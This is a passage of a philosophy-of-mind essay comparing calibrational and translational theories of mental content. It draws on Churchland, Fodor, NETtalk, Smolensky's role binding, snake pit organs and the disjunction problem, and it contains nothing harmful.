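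Calibration, like translation, can pair states with sentences. Churchland gives the example of an ammeter, an instrument that measures electric current. Calibrating it pairs each needle position with a proposition, such as "there is a 5-ampere current flowing in the circuit". He imagines an ammeter with a switch that puts a different dial behind the needle, marked with the strength of the magnetic field inside the instrument. The same needle position then goes with a different proposition, and both can be correct. A reliable relation between the needle and the current or the field justifies each pairing. The needle has no network of transitions for an engineer to match with inferences, because being at 5 amperes and being at 10 don't combine to produce anything.

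### Beings that see heat

Churchland uses imaginary beings to argue that sensations should be left out of meaning. *Qualia and Meaning* (Carrillo Canán and Vásquez Recinos, 2006) describes these beings in detail. They are like us except that their eyes respond only to infrared radiation and they can't feel temperature through their skin. Hot things presumably look whitish to them and cold things dark, as in a black-and-white infrared photograph. They speak English without the colour words, and their children learn "hot" and "cold" by looking. They believe, as we do, that fires are hot, that a warm thing warms a cooler one but never the reverse, and that food keeps better in a cold place.

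If sensations fixed meaning, we would have to translate their word "hot" as "white". On that translation, they would believe that a white body whitens a black one and that food keeps better in black places, and nearly everything they said about temperature would be false. If we translate "hot" as "hot", nearly all of it is true and agrees with what we say. Churchland concludes that the surrounding beliefs fix the meaning of the word and the sensation only prompts its use. On his definitions, their whitish sensation is of heat both objectively and subjectively, though a sensation that felt the same in us could be of whiteness in both ways.

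Carrillo Canán and Vásquez Recinos object that feelings do supply part of the meaning. When one of us says "come close to me because you are warm", she may simply want to feel warm. The imaginary beings could want warmth only for its effects, for instance to avoid dying of hypothermia, much as we might want to get away from radioactivity that we can't feel. The difference is real, but it lies mainly in the wish to feel warm, and Churchland had already made an exception for beliefs about how each group perceives temperature. A defender of the network theory can also treat it as a difference in role, because being cold leads us to seek company even when we are in no danger. On that view, "warm" doesn't have exactly the same role in the two languages, so the translation is very good but not perfect.

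### States with only one kind of content

Eighteenth-century chemists believed that things give off a substance called phlogiston when they burn, and that charcoal is rich in it. There is no such substance, but historians can still explain what the chemists believed, because they can follow the chemists' inferences. A chemist who believed that charcoal is rich in phlogiston, and that rusted metal has lost its phlogiston, would infer that heating the rust with charcoal should restore the metal. So his belief about charcoal has translational content.

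The belief has no obvious calibrational content. It can't indicate phlogiston, which doesn't exist, and it doesn't vary with his surroundings, since he keeps it at dinner and in his sleep. But a passing judgement such as "phlogiston is escaping from that candle" might reliably occur when something nearby is burning. Its calibrational content would then be combustion, though its translational content would still be a false claim about phlogiston.

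The response of the snake's pit organ is the reverse case, with calibrational content but no clear translation. A state that meant "a warm moving thing is near" should lead to other states, such as ones meaning that something is near and that it isn't cold. In the simple version of the example, the response leads to a strike when the snake is hungry, and to little else. "There is food", "something warm is near" and "strike now" all fit that pattern about equally well, so it doesn't pick out one sentence.

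The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars drew a similar distinction in 1960. Sachs (2018), in *In Defense of Picturing*, explains that "signifying" concerns the roles of expressions in a language, whereas "picturing" is a causal relation in which inner states map the surroundings. Sellars imagined a robot that scans its environment with radiation, records the results on a tape and steers by them. As its map improves, the robot gets around better. Sachs argues that Churchland's work on the brain develops Sellars's ideas, including picturing. But on Sachs's reading, Sellars didn't count picturing as a kind of meaning, whereas the Churchlands treat what a calibrated state indicates as a kind of content. So a follower of Sellars could accept every measurement of the snake's cells and still deny that their firing means anything.

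The disagreement with Sellars is partly about the word "content", but the two methods also differ in what they require of a system and in what they count as a mistake:

| | Calibrational content | Translational content |
|---|---|---|
| What fixes the content | The feature of the environment that states of this kind reliably indicate under standard conditions | The public sentence whose inferential role matches the state's transitions |
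| What the system must be like | Its states must depend reliably on its surroundings, and one such kind of state is enough | It must have several states whose transitions match the inferences between sentences |
| What counts as error | The state occurs when the feature is absent | The matching sentence is false, or a transition breaks the pattern that the system otherwise follows |

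## The argument from the absence of an inner code

A rattlesnake's heat-sensitive cells have calibrational content but no clear translation, because their firing leads to little besides a strike. The Churchlands suspected that most parts of a brain are in the same position, though Lancaster University reports their concession that some of its representations may be "quasi-linguistically structured". One can reconstruct an argument for calibration from this in four premises and a conclusion:

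1. To translate a state, an investigator needs discrete items that recombine and have inferential roles, as words and sentences do.
2. Most subsystems of a brain or network have no such items.
3. These subsystems represent the world all the same.
4. Calibration needs only a reliable relation between a state and a feature of the environment.
5. So we should assign content to the states of these subsystems by calibration.

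The word "most" reflects the Churchlands' concession, and it means that each subsystem needs its own argument. A language-like code in the areas that handle speech would not affect the argument about the pit organ. Likewise, we can't infer how people plan a holiday from the absence of sentences in a retina.

### What translation needs

The first premise is too strong. An engineer could translate the adding box even though none of its four states had any parts. So a subsystem could lack inner sentences and still be translatable.

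Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson loosen the requirement further by ascribing sentences to a whole agent. On Dennett's view, we work out what an agent ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. If such predictions reliably succeed, the agent has the beliefs. In his best-known example, the designer of a chess program complains that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark is true and useful to an opponent, but no line of the rival program's code contains this rule. The habit comes from many pieces of code working together.

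Davidson imagines an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter has to work out the speaker's beliefs and the meanings of her words together, by choosing the interpretation that makes her mostly right and mostly consistent. Davidson compares the sentences in belief reports to the numbers we use to record weights, much as Paul Churchland did with his "numerical attitudes". On either view, a belief report can be true of someone whose head contains nothing like a sentence.

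This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the lack of an inner code that people have no beliefs, but it helps much less with subsystems. "It wants its queen out early" is useful because the program meets thousands of different positions, and the remark, together with the assumption that the program is trying to win, predicts its moves in many of them. The snake's heat-sensitive cells have no aims and do only one sort of thing. We could say that they believe something warm is near, but a chart of their firing rates already predicts everything this belief would, and in more detail.

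Whole-agent ascription also gives the wrong kind of answer. The belief about the queen belongs to the chess program as a whole and isn't the content of any particular state inside it, whereas the argument is about particular states. Dennett does extend his method to parts, by breaking a clever agent down into simpler agents, and those into simpler ones still, until a plain mechanism can do each job. That may work for a fairly rich component, such as one that spots threats to the king. It adds almost nothing near the bottom, where the components just fire when something happens. (Davidson wouldn't go even this far, since he thought that only creatures with language have beliefs.)

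A weaker version of the premise therefore still holds. To translate a particular inner state, an investigator needs a pattern of transitions rich enough to compare with inferences. The question is then how many subsystems have such a pattern.

### Reasons to doubt an inner code

In *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (1990), Patricia Churchland and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski give several reasons for thinking that most cognition doesn't consist in handling inner sentences. One is a dilemma about chimpanzees and infants, who solve problems without speaking. If they do it with an inner code, we have to credit them with a full set of inner symbols and rules, and Churchland and Sejnowski see no evidence for that. If they do it in some entirely different way, then human thinking appeared suddenly in evolution, without precursors.

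Both options are bad for Fodor, and the second conflicts with what we know of brains. Human brains have the same kinds of neuron as other mammals' brains and much the same layout. Language came late, so it had to fit into a brain that already supported perception, memory and choice. Patricia Churchland illustrates the point with an imagined philosopher among humpback whales, which communicate by song. The whale might decide that all thinking is inner singing, and we would suspect it of mistaking its way of communicating for its way of thinking. In *Brainwork*, a review of a later book by Paul Churchland, McCauley (1993) identifies a similar complaint in that book, that a theory of knowledge based on propositions misses our continuity with infants and other species.

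A third possibility weakens the dilemma. Animals might have a simple inner code, with few symbols and rules, that they use for a few purposes, and humans might have extended it. This would be consistent with gradual evolution. Whether animals have such a code is an empirical question.

Other reasons concern the brain's wiring. People can recognize a picture or answer a simple true-or-false question in about half a second. A neuron needs around 5 milliseconds to receive signals and pass on the result, so the brain has time for only about 100 steps in sequence. An ordinary computer program can do very little in 100 steps. The brain manages because it does many things at once, and a single neuron in the cerebral cortex can have more than 10,000 output connections. Churchland and Sejnowski add that brains seem to store information in the connections between the same neurons that process it, whereas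 a conventional computer keeps its data at separate addresses. Damage to a brain therefore tends to blur memories instead of deleting them one by one.

These facts are strong evidence against the idea that a brain is built like a desktop computer, but weaker evidence against an inner code, because a code can run on parallel hardware. Many symbol-handling operations can take place side by side, each using only a few of the 100 steps. The time limit rules out long chains of inner inference behind a half-second judgement, but not short chains, or long ones when someone spends a minute thinking.

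The idea of an inner code also has a storage problem. The driver from earlier sections would agree that her tank holds less than 1,000 litres, less than 1,001 litres, and so on indefinitely. She can't have a stored sentence for every answer. A defender of the inner code will say that she stores a few sentences and derives the rest when asked. Patricia Churchland replies that the deriving mechanism would have to find the relevant sentences among everything the driver knows, and nobody has explained how it could do so without searching all of it. This is a serious difficulty, though any theory of memory has to explain how people retrieve the right information at the right time.

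### NETtalk

Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built a network called NETtalk in the 1980s that shows how a system can do a language task without a stock of rules. Its job is to turn English text into speech sounds. English spelling makes this awkward: the c in "cat" doesn't sound like the c in "city", and only the neighbouring letters show which sound is right. NETtalk takes in seven characters at a time and produces the sound of the middle one. It has three layers:

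- The input layer has 203 units, in seven groups of 29. Each group covers one character position, with a unit for each letter and three more for punctuation and word boundaries.
- The hidden layer has 80 units. Each of them has a connection from every input unit and a connection to every output unit.
- The output layer has 26 units. They stand for features of speech sounds, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate, and for stress and syllable boundaries.

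That makes 309 units and 203 × 80 + 80 × 26 = 18,320 connections. Churchland and Sejnowski count 18,629 adjustable weights, which is 309 more, so their total presumably includes a threshold for each unit.

The weights start at random values, so at first the output is babble. During training, a procedure called back-propagation compares the output with the correct sound, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. After training on many words, NETtalk pronounces English with few errors. It gets many irregular spellings right and does fairly well on words that weren't in its training set.

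To find out what the hidden units distinguished, the researchers listed 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as c with the hard sound in "cat". For each pairing, they ran the words containing it through the network and calculated each hidden unit's average activity. Typically, about 15 of the 80 units were very active and the rest were only slightly active. This gave 79 average activation vectors, and a cluster analysis showed which were close together.

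All the vowel vectors fell into one group and all the consonant vectors into another. Within the vowels, the pairings for each of the letters a, e, i, o and u formed a subgroup. Consonants were grouped more by sound than by spelling, so the vectors for the p and b sounds were neighbours. The researchers trained other networks from different random starting weights. Individual hidden units behaved quite differently from one network to the next, but the split between vowels and consonants and the grouping of the vowels appeared every time. The finer arrangement of the consonants varied more.

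No one programmed the category of vowels into NETtalk. It has no inner sentence such as "a is a vowel" and no rule for when c is hard. Yet its hidden activity differs between vowels and consonants, and between hard and soft c, as the task requires. So NETtalk is a clear example of a system that represents something without an inner code, if we are willing to say that it represents anything.

It is less clear how far this supports the claim about *most* subsystems. The grouping holds for averages, and a single input could lie some way from the average for its pairing. The designers also built discrete symbols into the input, where each unit stands for one character in one position. Most importantly, pronouncing a word involves no reasoning, so someone who thinks that people reason in an inner code has no particular grounds for expecting one in the mechanism for pronunciation. Churchland and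 Sejnowski present NETtalk as a demonstration of what networks can do and doubt that it resembles the way a brain reads.

### Systematicity

Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn published the classic attack on networks as models of thought in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observe that anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog, and they call this systematicity. An inner code explains it, because the two thoughts have the same parts and a thinker who can assemble the parts one way can assemble them the other way.

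Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that nothing guarantees that a network will be systematic. An engineer could wire up a network with a unit for "the dog chased the cat" and no unit for the reverse. Networks can be systematic too, but then we need to explain why every thinker's network is. If the explanation is that the network contains parts which recombine according to their role, it has an inner code after all, and the network is only the machinery on which the code runs. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the argument to animals. They think it very unlikely that any animal can pick out a situation where one thing is related to a second but not the situation with the two swapped. If that is right, the speechless creatures that the Churchlands appeal to are evidence against the Churchlands' own view.

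A small calculation shows what networks can do about this. Suppose that a network represents dog by the activation vector (1, 2) and cat by (3, 1). Adding them gives (4, 3) no matter which animal did the chasing, so simple addition loses the difference. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described a way of binding each item to its role before adding. Let the role of chaser be (0.6, 0.8) and the role of chased be (0.8, −0.6). To bind an item to a role, multiply each number in the item's vector by each number in the role's vector, which gives four products:

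| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog as chaser | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Cat as chased | 2.4 | −1.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Sum: the dog chased the cat | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Swapping the animals and repeating the procedure gives (2.6, 1.8, 2.2, −0.4), so the two thoughts now have different vectors. The next layer can also recover who did the chasing, using one unit that applies weights of 0.6 and 0.8 to units 1 and 2, and another that applies the same weights to units 3 and 4. For the first thought, these give 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which form the vector for dog, (1, 2). For the swapped thought, they give (3, 1), the vector for cat.

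No unit in the table stands for the dog, and the vector (3, −1, 2, 1) doesn't contain (1, 2) as a separate piece. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts therefore aren't really there and so can't cause anything. I don't find this persuasive as it stands, because the next layer's activity depends on which animal was bound to which role. Their better objection is that this kind of binding allows a network to be systematic but doesn't force it to be, which leaves open the original question of why thinkers are always systematic. However, an inner code doesn't force it either, since a symbol system could have a rule for building "the dog chased the cat" and no rule for building "the cat chased the dog". The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa has argued on such grounds that neither side has explained systematicity.

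Nobody can establish the second premise of the argument about content just by looking at a list of activity levels. The items recombine even though they aren't discrete, and a translator who knows the role vectors can pair (3, −1, 2, 1) with an English sentence and do the same for every other combination.

### Evidence from infants, animals and recent networks

Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum revived the case for an inner code in *The Best Game in Town* (2023). They describe a language of thought by six features that tend to occur together: discrete parts, parts that keep their identity in different roles, a structure of predicates and arguments, logical operators such as "not" and "or", availability for inference, and abstract content. A representation can have several of these without all six. They argue that experiments have found clusters of these features in adult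 vision, in snap social judgements, in infants and in animals.

The infant experiments bear most directly on the Churchlands' dilemma. In one, babies of 12 and 19 months watched two different objects whose tops looked the same. A cup scooped up one of them so that only its top showed. The babies then saw the object left outside, so they could work out which one was in the cup. They looked longer when the cup turned out to hold the wrong object, as if they had reasoned "A or B, not A, so B".

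A sceptic can reply that long looks show what the babies expected, but not the form in which they represented it. A baby might keep track of two objects and two places and rule out possibilities without anything that works like the word "or". That seems a fair reply to any single experiment, but it gets weaker as the same pattern turns up in different tasks. It no longer seems right to say, as Churchland and Sejnowski did in 1990, that there is no evidence for an inner code in speechless creatures. But Quilty-Dunn and his colleagues accept that parts of the mind use other formats, such as images. They disagree with the Churchlands largely about whether language-like subsystems are common or rare, and nobody yet knows how to count subsystems.

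Artificial networks can also learn to behave systematically without a designer building in an inner code. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported training a standard network on a long series of tiny made-up languages, each with its own word meanings. Given a few examples from a new language, the network interpreted new combinations of words about as well as people did, although it failed on some kinds of longer and more complex sequences. In *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization* (2025), Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug found that ordinary networks can learn to handle new combinations of familiar task components if they are large enough and their training covers enough of the possible tasks.

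But the same work also partly supports Fodor's side. Redhardt and colleagues found that when a network does generalize in this way, a simple linear readout can recover the components from its hidden activity. Another 2025 paper, *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Yukang Yang and colleagues, studied how language models continue patterns such as A-B-A when the items are arbitrary. Some parts of the model convert the items into something like variables, others predict which variable comes next, and others retrieve the item that goes with it. This looks a lot like Fodor and Pylyshyn's prediction that a systematic network will turn out to be running a code. But the code is a limited one, for one kind of task, and the models learned from huge amounts of human language, so it tells us little about snakes.

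The second premise is well supported for early sensory pathways and for networks like NETtalk. It is still an open question for subsystems that reason or that track which thing acted on which, and the evidence there supports Fodor somewhat more than it once did.

### From representing to indicating

The third premise says that subsystems without an inner code still represent the world. How much this premise can support depends on what "represent" means. If it means "reliably indicate", the premise is true of the pit organ, but also of smoke, tree rings and any thermometer. On that reading, the premise assumes that calibration is the right way to assign content, so it can't help to show it. If "represent" means something more, such as guiding behaviour as a stand-in for something else, we need a reason to think that the subsystem's states do that. Followers of Sellars would accept that the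 states indicate things but refuse to call this meaning.

To explain why NETtalk pronounces both "cat" and "city" correctly, we have to mention that its hidden activity differs between the hard and soft c, and that the output layer uses this difference. Otherwise, the explanation would be a list of the network's 18,629 weights. Similarly, the snake's strike makes sense once we know that the neurons fire when something warm is nearby. This seems enough to justify talking of representation, at least in a modest sense.

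The fourth premise, that calibration needs only a reliable relation, is true by definition. It shows that the method is easy to apply, not that it gives the right answer. Churchland and Sejnowski describe a network that illustrates the difference. Sidney Lehky and Sejnowski trained it to determine the shape of a surface from its shading. At any point on a curved surface, there is a direction in which it curves most and, at right angles to that, a direction in which it curves least. The network received shaded images of simple curved surfaces and learned to output both amounts of curvature and the direction of greatest curvature, wherever the light came from.

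After training, the experimenters tested the hidden units with bars of light, as neuroscientists test cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Many of the units responded best to a bar or an edge at a certain angle, as cells in the visual cortex do. In this network, the hidden units are an intermediate step in computing curvature and play no part in finding edges, although since the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel in 1962 it had seemed natural to conclude that cells with such responses detect the edges of objects. To discover a unit's role, one has to look at where its signals go, which Churchland and Sejnowski call its projective field, as well as at what activates it.

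An investigator with a calibration chart could report that a hidden unit means "bar at 45 degrees", while a second investigator, who used only shaded surfaces, could report that it means something about curvature. Both would have found a reliable relation. Perhaps the second is right because shaded surfaces are the network's normal environment, but then the unit's content depends largely on which conditions count as standard. Any account based on indication faces the question of whether content should depend on use as well as on reliability.

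Some states lack both an inner code and a suitable relation to the environment. For example, activity that prepares an arm movement occurs before the movement, and a face can be remembered when it is absent. Churchland and Sejnowski expect cell responses to match outside events most neatly in early sensory areas, and suggest that the match may break down in higher areas, where motivation and planning also affect what a cell does. Calibration may therefore be of little help in assigning content to such states, even if translation is of no help either.

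### Methodological solipsism

The Churchlands had a further reason for preferring calibration, which applies even where there is an inner code. It concerns a research policy that Fodor defends in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980). Solipsism is the view that nothing exists outside one's own mind. Fodor proposed that psychologists should explain thinking as if this were true, using only the formal properties of inner states, though he didn't believe it himself.

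The policy has a sensible motive. Suppose the float in the driver's tank sticks, so the gauge reads "full" when the tank is nearly empty, and she drives past the last petrol station for 80 miles. To explain why, we need to know that she believed the tank was full, but not that she was wrong. Fodor also feared that a psychology that included people's relations to their surroundings would have to wait for the other sciences. For example, psychologists would need chemists to tell them what salt is before they could say what someone's thoughts about salt are related to.

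The Churchlands objected that this leaves out the link between organisms and the world. A snake that survives by catching mice must have states that are connected with mice, and a psychology that explains its survival has to include that connection.

Marras replied that the policy still leaves room for narrow content. The policy would exclude content altogether only if it led to a purely syntactic theory of the mind, like the one the philosopher Stephen Stich had recently proposed, in which psychology describes inner symbols and how they are processed but not what they mean. Marras argued that nothing in the policy requires such a theory.

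Narrow content is the part of a thought's content that doesn't depend on the thinker's surroundings. The usual illustration is Hilary Putnam's 1975 thought experiment, in which someone on Earth has an exact double on a planet where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. When the two of them think "water is wet", they are thinking about different liquids, but they go through the same inner steps and reach for a glass in the same circumstances. The content their thoughts share is narrow content. Exact doubles always share it, so a psychologist can appeal to it without breaking Fodor's rule.

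I think Marras is right on the point he addresses. Psychologists who follow Fodor's policy can say that the driver stayed on the road because of what she believed, without describing her as shuffling meaningless marks. But narrow content can't supply the missing connection with the world, because it's defined as the part of content that would stay the same if the world were replaced by another. It can't establish that the Earth thinker is thinking about water. A defender of Fodor could reply that this is a job for some other theory, not for psychology. If so, calibration is one candidate for that theory.

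Fodor's worry about having to wait for chemistry doesn't seem to apply to the simplest cases. Calibrating a snake's pit organ, for example, requires some physics but not a complete physics.

In the argument at the start of this section, calibration is a substitute for translation where translation isn't available. But the exchange over solipsism suggests that a system with an inner code may need both, with translation for how its states lead to one another and something like calibration for how they connect to the world. Block's theory has this structure, since it includes a separate component for reference.

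### Other ways to assign content

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. They imply that calibration is available for certain states and that translation isn't. To conclude that we *should* use calibration, we would also need to assume either that there are no other methods, which is false, or that calibration is better than the others.

Ruth Millikan and others hold instead that a state's content depends on the biological function of the mechanisms that produce and use it, which in turn depends on what helped the animal's ancestors survive. The snake's cells respond to any warm moving thing, but those responses helped its ancestors by getting them food. Neither this method nor calibration needs an inner code, but they may assign different contents. Calibration gives "warm moving thing near", while this method might give "prey here".

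Another way to give a system's states meaning is to compare the relations among them with the relations among things in the world, as we do when we check a map. A dot on an unlabelled map can stand for Leeds because of its position among the other dots, even though it indicates nothing by itself and doesn't react when a town is near. Theories that locate content in a network's activation space develop this idea.

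Egan offers a different option for systems that compute: a computational theory specifies which mathematical function a mechanism computes, and the mechanism's states get mathematical contents as the inputs and outputs of that function. We then add a description of what the mechanism represents in its surroundings to suit our purposes. For the shape-from-shading network, the basic description would be about numbers that measure brightness and curvature. This resembles translation because it matches the system's transitions with steps in something we already understand, but those steps are mathematical rather than ordinary inferences between sentences.

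These methods give different results for the pattern in NETtalk's hidden layer when the network reaches the c in "cat". Calibration gives something like "a c with a hard sound, in the middle position". A method based on function might give an instruction, "make a k sound", if we count the designers' purpose or the training as the source of the function. The mathematical description gives a set of 80 values partway through a calculation that turns 203 numbers into 26. All three are compatible with everything we know about how the network works, and its lack of inner sentences doesn't favour any of them.

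## Objections to calibrational content: error, distance, grain and use

A rattlesnake's response to a hot stone is a false alarm only if the response means "warm moving thing" rather than "warm moving thing or hot stone". Reliable indication doesn't obviously favour the narrower meaning. Every theory that bases content on indication faces this difficulty, and calibration faces several others.

### The disjunction problem

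To put numbers on the problem, keep the earlier figures for the pit organ, but let F be "a warm animal is near", so that anything else counts as a false alarm. In 10,000 moments the cells respond 288 times, and 190 of those responses are to animals. Suppose that leaves, warmed by the sun and moving in the wind, cause 90 of the 98 false alarms. That is 0.0090 of the 0.0098 false-alarm probability. The probability of a warm animal, given a response, is still 0.66, but:

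P(warm animal or leaf | S) = (0.0190 + 0.0090) / 0.0288 ≈ 0.97

If the snake's response means whatever it indicates most reliably, it means "warm animal or leaf", and the snake makes no error when it strikes at a leaf. Adding the causes of the remaining eight false alarms to this content raises its probability, given the response, to 1. The content is then "something that sets off this response is near", which cannot be false when the response occurs.

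In Fodor's well-known example, a person sees a cow on a dark night and takes it for a horse. If cows sometimes cause the "horse" state, the state seems to mean "horse or cow on a dark night". Ryder points out that the same problem arises even when nobody has made a mistake. The thought of a bone can make someone think of a dog. This isn't a mistaken sighting of a dog, but the bone would still count among the causes of the "dog" state.

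A quick reply is to reverse the probability and measure how often the response follows each thing. Suppose that warm moving leaves are nearby 3% of the time, and never at the same time as an animal. The cells respond to 95% of animals but only 30% of leaves, and for "animal or leaf" the figure is 56%. This measure favours the animal, but it also favours narrower contents, just as the original measure favours broader ones. "Warm animal right in front of the snake's nose" would probably score higher than 95%. Ryder describes a similar problem with tubas. The judgement "there is a tuba" correlates most strongly with a tuba at close range in good light, but good light isn't part of what the judgement is about.

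### Attempts to make room for error

The definition of calibrational content mentions standard conditions, so an investigator could try to exclude sunny afternoons as non-standard. Many rattlesnakes hunt after dark, when leaves are cool. If she counts only those hours, and the other figures stay the same, animals account for 190 of 198 responses, or 96%. But she needs a reason for excluding the afternoons. We can tell that a thermometer with a leaking tube is broken without first deciding what the column means, whereas nothing in the snake is broken on a sunny afternoon. If she excludes the afternoons because the response goes wrong then, she has already decided that it is about animals, which is the circularity that Ryder found in Dretske's "channel conditions". If she excludes them because the snake doesn't hunt then, she is appealing to what the response is for.

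Dretske made that kind of appeal in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, illustrates it with a person whose inner state V occurs when a cow is present, and sometimes when a horse is. V comes to make her fetch a milking stool. This is useful only when the animal is a cow, so V's connection with cows strengthens the link between V and the stool. V thereby acquires the function of indicating cows, and it misrepresents when a horse later triggers it. Dretske accepts that V moves her muscles through its physical properties alone, but its connection with cows explains why V is wired to fetching a stool rather than a saddle.

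Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, raises a dilemma for this account. If V has to match cows perfectly while she is learning, its content is clear, but she can't make a mistake until she leaves the environment she learned in, and real learners make mistakes while they learn. A looser match allows for those mistakes but leaves V's content unclear, because V loosely matches many things. For example, a state that makes a bird peck might correlate to varying degrees with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks. Food follows often enough in each case that the reward doesn't single one out.

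Appealing to natural selection runs into the same problem. If the snake's response means "prey here", as it could on Millikan's approach, then responding to a leaf is an error. But mice were also warm moving things, so a mechanism for detecting either would have produced the same meals. Karen Neander's *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist* discusses a similar case in toads. A toad hunts things of roughly the right size that are long and move in the direction of their length, as a worm does. When one goes past, T5-2 cells in the toad's midbrain fire rapidly. A cricket, a millipede or a strip of cardboard can also trigger them. A worm that an experimenter strings up and moves sideways doesn't fit the description, because it isn't moving in the direction of its length.

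Neander argues that the cells represent something worm-like, because an explanation of how vision works has to begin with visible features, and being nutritious isn't visible. On her reading, the cells make no error when they respond to the cardboard. They can still go wrong, for instance if brain damage makes them fire at a cricket that is moving sideways. By the same reasoning, the snake's cells represent a warm moving thing, so they make no error when they respond to a sun-warmed leaf blowing about. Appeals to function allow for error, but their defenders disagree about whether this case is one.

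Fodor's own repair, which doesn't appeal to history, requires the wrong causes to depend on the right one but not the other way round. He calls this condition asymmetric dependence. Cows on dark nights cause the "horse" state only because horses do, but a person could learn to tell cows from horses and still respond to horses.

The result of applying Fodor's condition to the snake depends heavily on which change we imagine. If we dull the snake's membrane until mice no longer set off the cells, leaves won't set them off either, so the responses to leaves seem to depend on the responses to mice. If we instead give the mice thick coats that keep their heat in, the cells would stop responding to mice but still respond to leaves. In both cases the responses depend on a sensitivity to warm moving things, so Fodor's condition seems to lead to the same modest content as Neander's argument.

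Buckner bases a state's content on how an animal learns from its own mistakes. Many brains, and some artificial networks, learn by predicting their next inputs and adjusting themselves to reduce the error. For Buckner, a state's content is whatever this kind of learning is likely to make it indicate better, if learning changes it at all. Suppose a plastic decoy sets off an animal's "duck" state, so the animal expects quacking and feathers. When neither appears, it gives more weight to quacking in future, without needing an outside teacher to correct it. Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. He argues that her state meant "cat" even while she was applying it to a tiger, because she would very likely learn the difference.

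Experimenters can test this. Ravens behave differently when hiding food if another raven is watching. Sceptics suggested that they were responding only to the direction of the other bird's gaze and did not understand seeing. Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Buckner let ravens learn to steal food by watching through a peephole as an experimenter hid it. Later the ravens hid food beside an open peephole while a loudspeaker played raven sounds from the other side. They could see no rival whose gaze they might follow, yet they guarded their food as they did when a rival was visible. A state that can come to respond to a new cue like this is probably about being seen.

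Fodor remarked that a frog will go on snapping at pellets forever, whereas he can find out that something he swatted only looked like a fly, and correct his mistake. Buckner concludes that a creature that never corrects its errors, like this frog, has no content of the ambitious kind. An experimenter could test the snake by repeatedly presenting it with heated, moving leaves. If it stopped striking while its cells kept firing as before, the learning would have happened downstream of them, and by this standard the cells themselves wouldn't represent animals. That seems the likely result, because the membrane warms up regardless of what the snake has learned.

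Calibration can't by itself distinguish a mistake from a broad content. Buckner's test can do so where an animal can correct its own states, but it makes content depend on future learning as well as on present reliability. For a rigid detector, the fairest reading is the modest one, which assigns the broad content. When a snake strikes at a leaf blowing past, the strike is wasted, but the snake's cells have correctly represented that something warm is moving.

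### Distance

Another problem is which link in the causal chain the state is about. A mouse sets off the response by giving off infrared radiation, which moves a warm patch across the membrane and makes the nerve fire faster. Unlike mice and leaves, which are rival causes, these links all occur together. Ryder describes the same problem with a fuel gauge, whose needle varies with the level of petrol but also with the current in the wire behind the dial.

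Assigning content by reliability favours the nearest cause of a response. If a warm patch crosses the membrane on 285 of the 288 occasions when the cells respond, the probability of a patch given a response is 0.99. This is higher than the probability of "animal or leaf", and "warm patch" is not a disjunction. Likewise, a thermometer tracks the temperature of its own alcohol more reliably than the temperature of the room.

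Fodor's answer, as Ryder reports it, relies on the many ways a state can arise. Someone can come to think there is a tuba in the room by seeing it, by hearing it, or because a friend mentions it. Given suitable background beliefs, practically any pattern of activity in the sense organs could lead to the thought. The list of patterns is endless, so no law of nature connects the thought with the list, but the thought does depend in a lawful way on the tuba.

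This works for beliefs but not for a hard-wired sense organ, which has only one route. Ryder suggests that one could accept that such states are about what happens at the receptors. Other states fall in between and have a few routes. If some state in the snake's midbrain occurs whether the snake detects a mouse by heat or by sight, then neither a warm patch on the membrane nor a small shape on the retina accompanies it every time, but a mouse usually does. An opponent can still say that the state means "warm patch or small shape", and Fodor's argument has little force against a list of only two items. But the list becomes less plausible as the number of routes grows.

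An investigator can draw up one accurate chart relating the cells nearest the membrane to the membrane, and another relating them to mice. Calibration gives no grounds for calling either one the real content, but this matters little as long as she reports which one she measured. It is a serious problem only for someone who wants every state to have a single content.

### Grain and the face cells

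Even at a fixed distance, a state correlates with many features of an object. Ryder notes that a state that indicates a tuba also indicates a brass instrument, even if the person in that state doesn't know what a brass instrument is. Cells that neuroscientists describe as representing faces also respond to face-like shapes, and perhaps to two dots above a curved line.

Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, concludes that scientists choose between descriptions of what a state represents for practical reasons. A biologist explaining a frog's place in its pond will write that the frog's state represents a fly, but "small dark moving thing" is better for explaining how its eyes and brain work. Egan accepts that the inner states are real and that they track the surroundings in a measurable way. On her account, the explanation consists of the mathematical function that a mechanism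 computes, how it computes it, and facts about which states go with which outside conditions. The content is a "gloss" on this theory. It links the theory to the ability that people wanted explained, helps readers follow the explanation, and can serve as a placeholder for a mechanism that nobody has worked out yet.

Neander objects that the researchers' aims are themselves mental states with content. If all content depends on someone's aims, the content of those aims needs explaining too. Egan can reply that she is describing what cognitive scientists do when they ascribe content, not offering a theory of people's intentions. That answers the charge of circularity but leaves the intentions unexplained. Neander also thinks that the two explanations in the frog case aren't equivalent. An ecologist needs the concept of prey to describe what a toad eats, but the toad doesn't need it. Only an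 explanation of the toad's own recognition has to specify what the toad represents.

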